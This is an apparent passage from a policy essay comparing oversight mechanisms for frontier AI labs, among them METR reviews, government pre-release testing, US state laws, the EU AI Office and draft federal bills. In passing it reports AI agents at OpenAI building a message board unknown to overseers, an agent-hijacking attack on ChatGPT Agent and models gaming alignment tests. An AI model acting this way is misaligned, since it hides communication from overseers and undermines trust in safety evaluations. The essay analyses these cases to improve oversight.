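Mowshowitz's more serious criticism is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. All four study models, tests or monitoring, yet it was people at OpenAI who let the hacking tests continue in June and restart in July. An evaluator who studies a training run may never learn who approved it. METR had asked to analyze internal incidents, citing Hugging Face as an example, and OpenAI admitted that its agreement was narrower than METR's proposal.

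Staff may also be reluctant to talk. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's Hugging Face report, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair, but other employees may become more careful about what they tell an assessor.

Goodfire helps OpenAI's researchers debug a model, which is closer to consulting than to auditing. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down, which suggests some independence. OpenAI says the four agreements support its commitments under the Accord, which gives it until December 31 to hire an external auditor, but it would be a stretch to count Goodfire as that auditor.

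### Government testers who need an invitation

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute also test models before release. Neither depends on an AI company for money or staff, so both do better than METR on the first two of the six tests. But they too need a company's agreement to test its models. The US executive order of June 2026 left this testing voluntary.

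These government teams can find problems that companies miss. In 2025 the American center found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users. Its experts first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the AI agent, and the attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

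Voluntary testers lack a bank examiner's power to tell a company to wait, as GPT-5.5 shows. OpenAI changed the model's safeguards after testing found problems, and said its own tests confirmed that the final version blocked every verified serious method of getting hacking help. The UK institute could not properly test that version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so the public had to rely on OpenAI's account.

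Testing before release would also have missed the research model behind most of the July attack.

### What state laws require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely on companies to report on themselves. Under SB 53, large frontier developers must publish their safety frameworks and report any critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury. They must also send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The office that will oversee them is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which also examines banks.

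Short deadlines help only if a company notices an incident. If OpenAI did not learn of the Medicare breach until September, a 72-hour deadline would have made little difference. California's definition of an incident is also narrow. It counts a loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured. It separately covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether the Hugging Face attack qualifies. California keeps the individual reports confidential and will publish only anonymous summaries each year.

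New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company its law covers.

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The audits begin in 2028. A company won't be able to refuse an audit, but it will probably choose and pay its own auditor, as companies do for financial audits. The value of the audits will also depend on the standard auditors use. If they mainly check whether a company followed its own safety framework, a vague framework will make the audit easier to pass.

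Nobody has yet settled what a good AI audit includes. AVERI, which former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, has proposed four levels of assurance (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). Such a scale would help in Illinois, because a two-week document review and a year of work inside the company could otherwise both count as an "independent audit".

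### The European Union's AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office has much stronger powers than any American state regulator. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. If these aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the source code. The Commission can then require the company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

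A company that refuses access or supplies misleading information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the limit would be $600 million.

The office's main weakness is that it works from a distance. The Act's rules for evaluating general-purpose models provide for access to the model and its code, but not for stationing anyone at the company. The office therefore has to know what to ask for, and in June 2026 nobody outside OpenAI knew that its agents had built a message board. The Act also applies mainly to models on the European market. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice promise to manage risks throughout a model's development, but the office may have little power over a research model that never leaves an American laboratory.

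### Evaluators by right

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in the US Congress that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to evaluate frontier models and block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Only the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

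The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If it became law in April 2027, most of them would take effect in October 2028.

AI companies say they support some government power of this kind. Amodei points out that he publicly argued in June for letting the government block model releases. But *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, also discusses a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. Critics of the bill, including Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, say it would override much of state law and set an "enormously high bar" for blocking a model. If the bar is that high, the government could rarely use the power. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the bill better.

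The table applies the six tests to each kind of check, from those that need the company's consent to those that don't.

| Check | Who chooses the checkers? | Who pays? | What can they see? | Is consent needed? | Can they stop work? | What does the public learn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's October review | Anthropic | METR's donors | One internal report | Yes | No | The full review, though Anthropic could have vetoed it |
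| METR's team at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Roughly what internal risk assessors see | Yes | No | Findings, with redactions METR can dispute |
| OpenAI's assessors | OpenAI | METR's donors; unclear for the others | Selected models, data and staff | Yes | No | Depends on the assessor |
| US and UK government testing | Governments | Taxpayers | Models and information the company supplies | Yes | No | Some of the results |
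| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Probably the company | Probably the company | Unclear | No | Probably not | Unclear |
| EU AI Office | The EU | Mostly taxpayers | Documents, models and source code | No | Yes, by restricting or withdrawing a model | Probably little except formal decisions |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The US government | Unclear | The company's work, from inside | No | Yes, by blocking a model | Unclear |

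### Should AI companies have inspectors?

Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers who left OpenAI, said that in his last week there he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised them far more. He asked his colleagues why they were having these conversations, and nobody had a good answer. His account makes a good case for inspectors with a legal right of entry, who would not have to negotiate for access or worry that a harsh report would end their visits.

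The power to compel companies is useful even if inspectors rarely use it. OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards late in the process. A government that could have delayed the release would probably not have needed to issue an order, because OpenAI would have sent the final version in time for testing to avoid a delay.

Companies' first objection is security, because an evaluator who knows how a leading model works could take that knowledge to a rival or become a target for foreign spies. The worry is serious for model architecture and training methods, which is why Anthropic withholds the architecture even from METR. It is a weaker reason to withhold logs, incident records and approvals, where an inspector would have found the main failures of 2026. Federal law also makes it a crime for government employees to disclose trade secrets without authorization, which protects companies more than a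 contract with a nonprofit does.

Government inspectors could be captured too, as the nuclear and aviation regulators show, and they would get the same job offers as METR's staff. American law bars many senior bank examiners from working for a bank they recently examined until a year after they leave the government. A similar rule for AI would help, though it would shrink an already small pool of recruits.

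Many people in the field worry more about expertise. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving a personal view, warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies seldom make claims precise enough to prove or disprove. A model can also do well on an alignment test because its training taught it to game the test. If Cotra is right, officially certifying a model as safe could be worse than not certifying it, because people would believe the certificate.

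That is a strong argument against asking inspectors to certify models, but a much weaker one against having them check plain facts, such as who approved a restart. Government teams can also build real technical skill, as the work on ChatGPT Agent showed, although it takes years.

If every new model had to wait for approval, the delay could lose companies money and hold up people who could use a better model for medicine or to repair software. A power to pause one training run or test for a few days would do far less harm. OpenAI's own September halt lasted up to 11 days, and the company still released models that autumn.

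Politicians could also misuse an inspectorate. Anthropic clashed with the US Department of War in early 2026, and Amodei says its public stance could have seriously damaged the company. Any administration could send inspectors more often to the AI companies it disliked. Published findings, a right to appeal in court and fixed terms for the regulator's leaders would limit this.

The case is therefore strongest for inspectors with narrow powers to read records, talk to staff in private, and order a short pause when the records don't match the company's claims. A broader power to license every model would require better measurements than anyone has.

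### What an inspector would still need from the company

Even an inspector with strong powers would have to rely on the company's own system for most of the work. An inspector who arrived at OpenAI in July could have asked why nobody was monitoring the models' written reasoning during the hacking tests, but would have had no alerts to read because no system had produced any. To carry out an order to stop a run, the company would also need something like Control Room and someone awake with the authority to use it.

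Inspectors would need the company to name an owner for each safety project, or they would spend their visits working out whom to ask. They would also need the company to have internal auditors, because a team of six inspectors can't sample thousands of training jobs but can check whether the auditors sampled them properly. Bank examiners already use banks' internal audits this way, and they examine a bank more closely when its audits are poor.

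Inspectors would depend most of all on employees. The OpenAI team that saw the agents' messages in May could also have told an inspector with a private office on site, but only if its members had realized the messages were worth mentioning.
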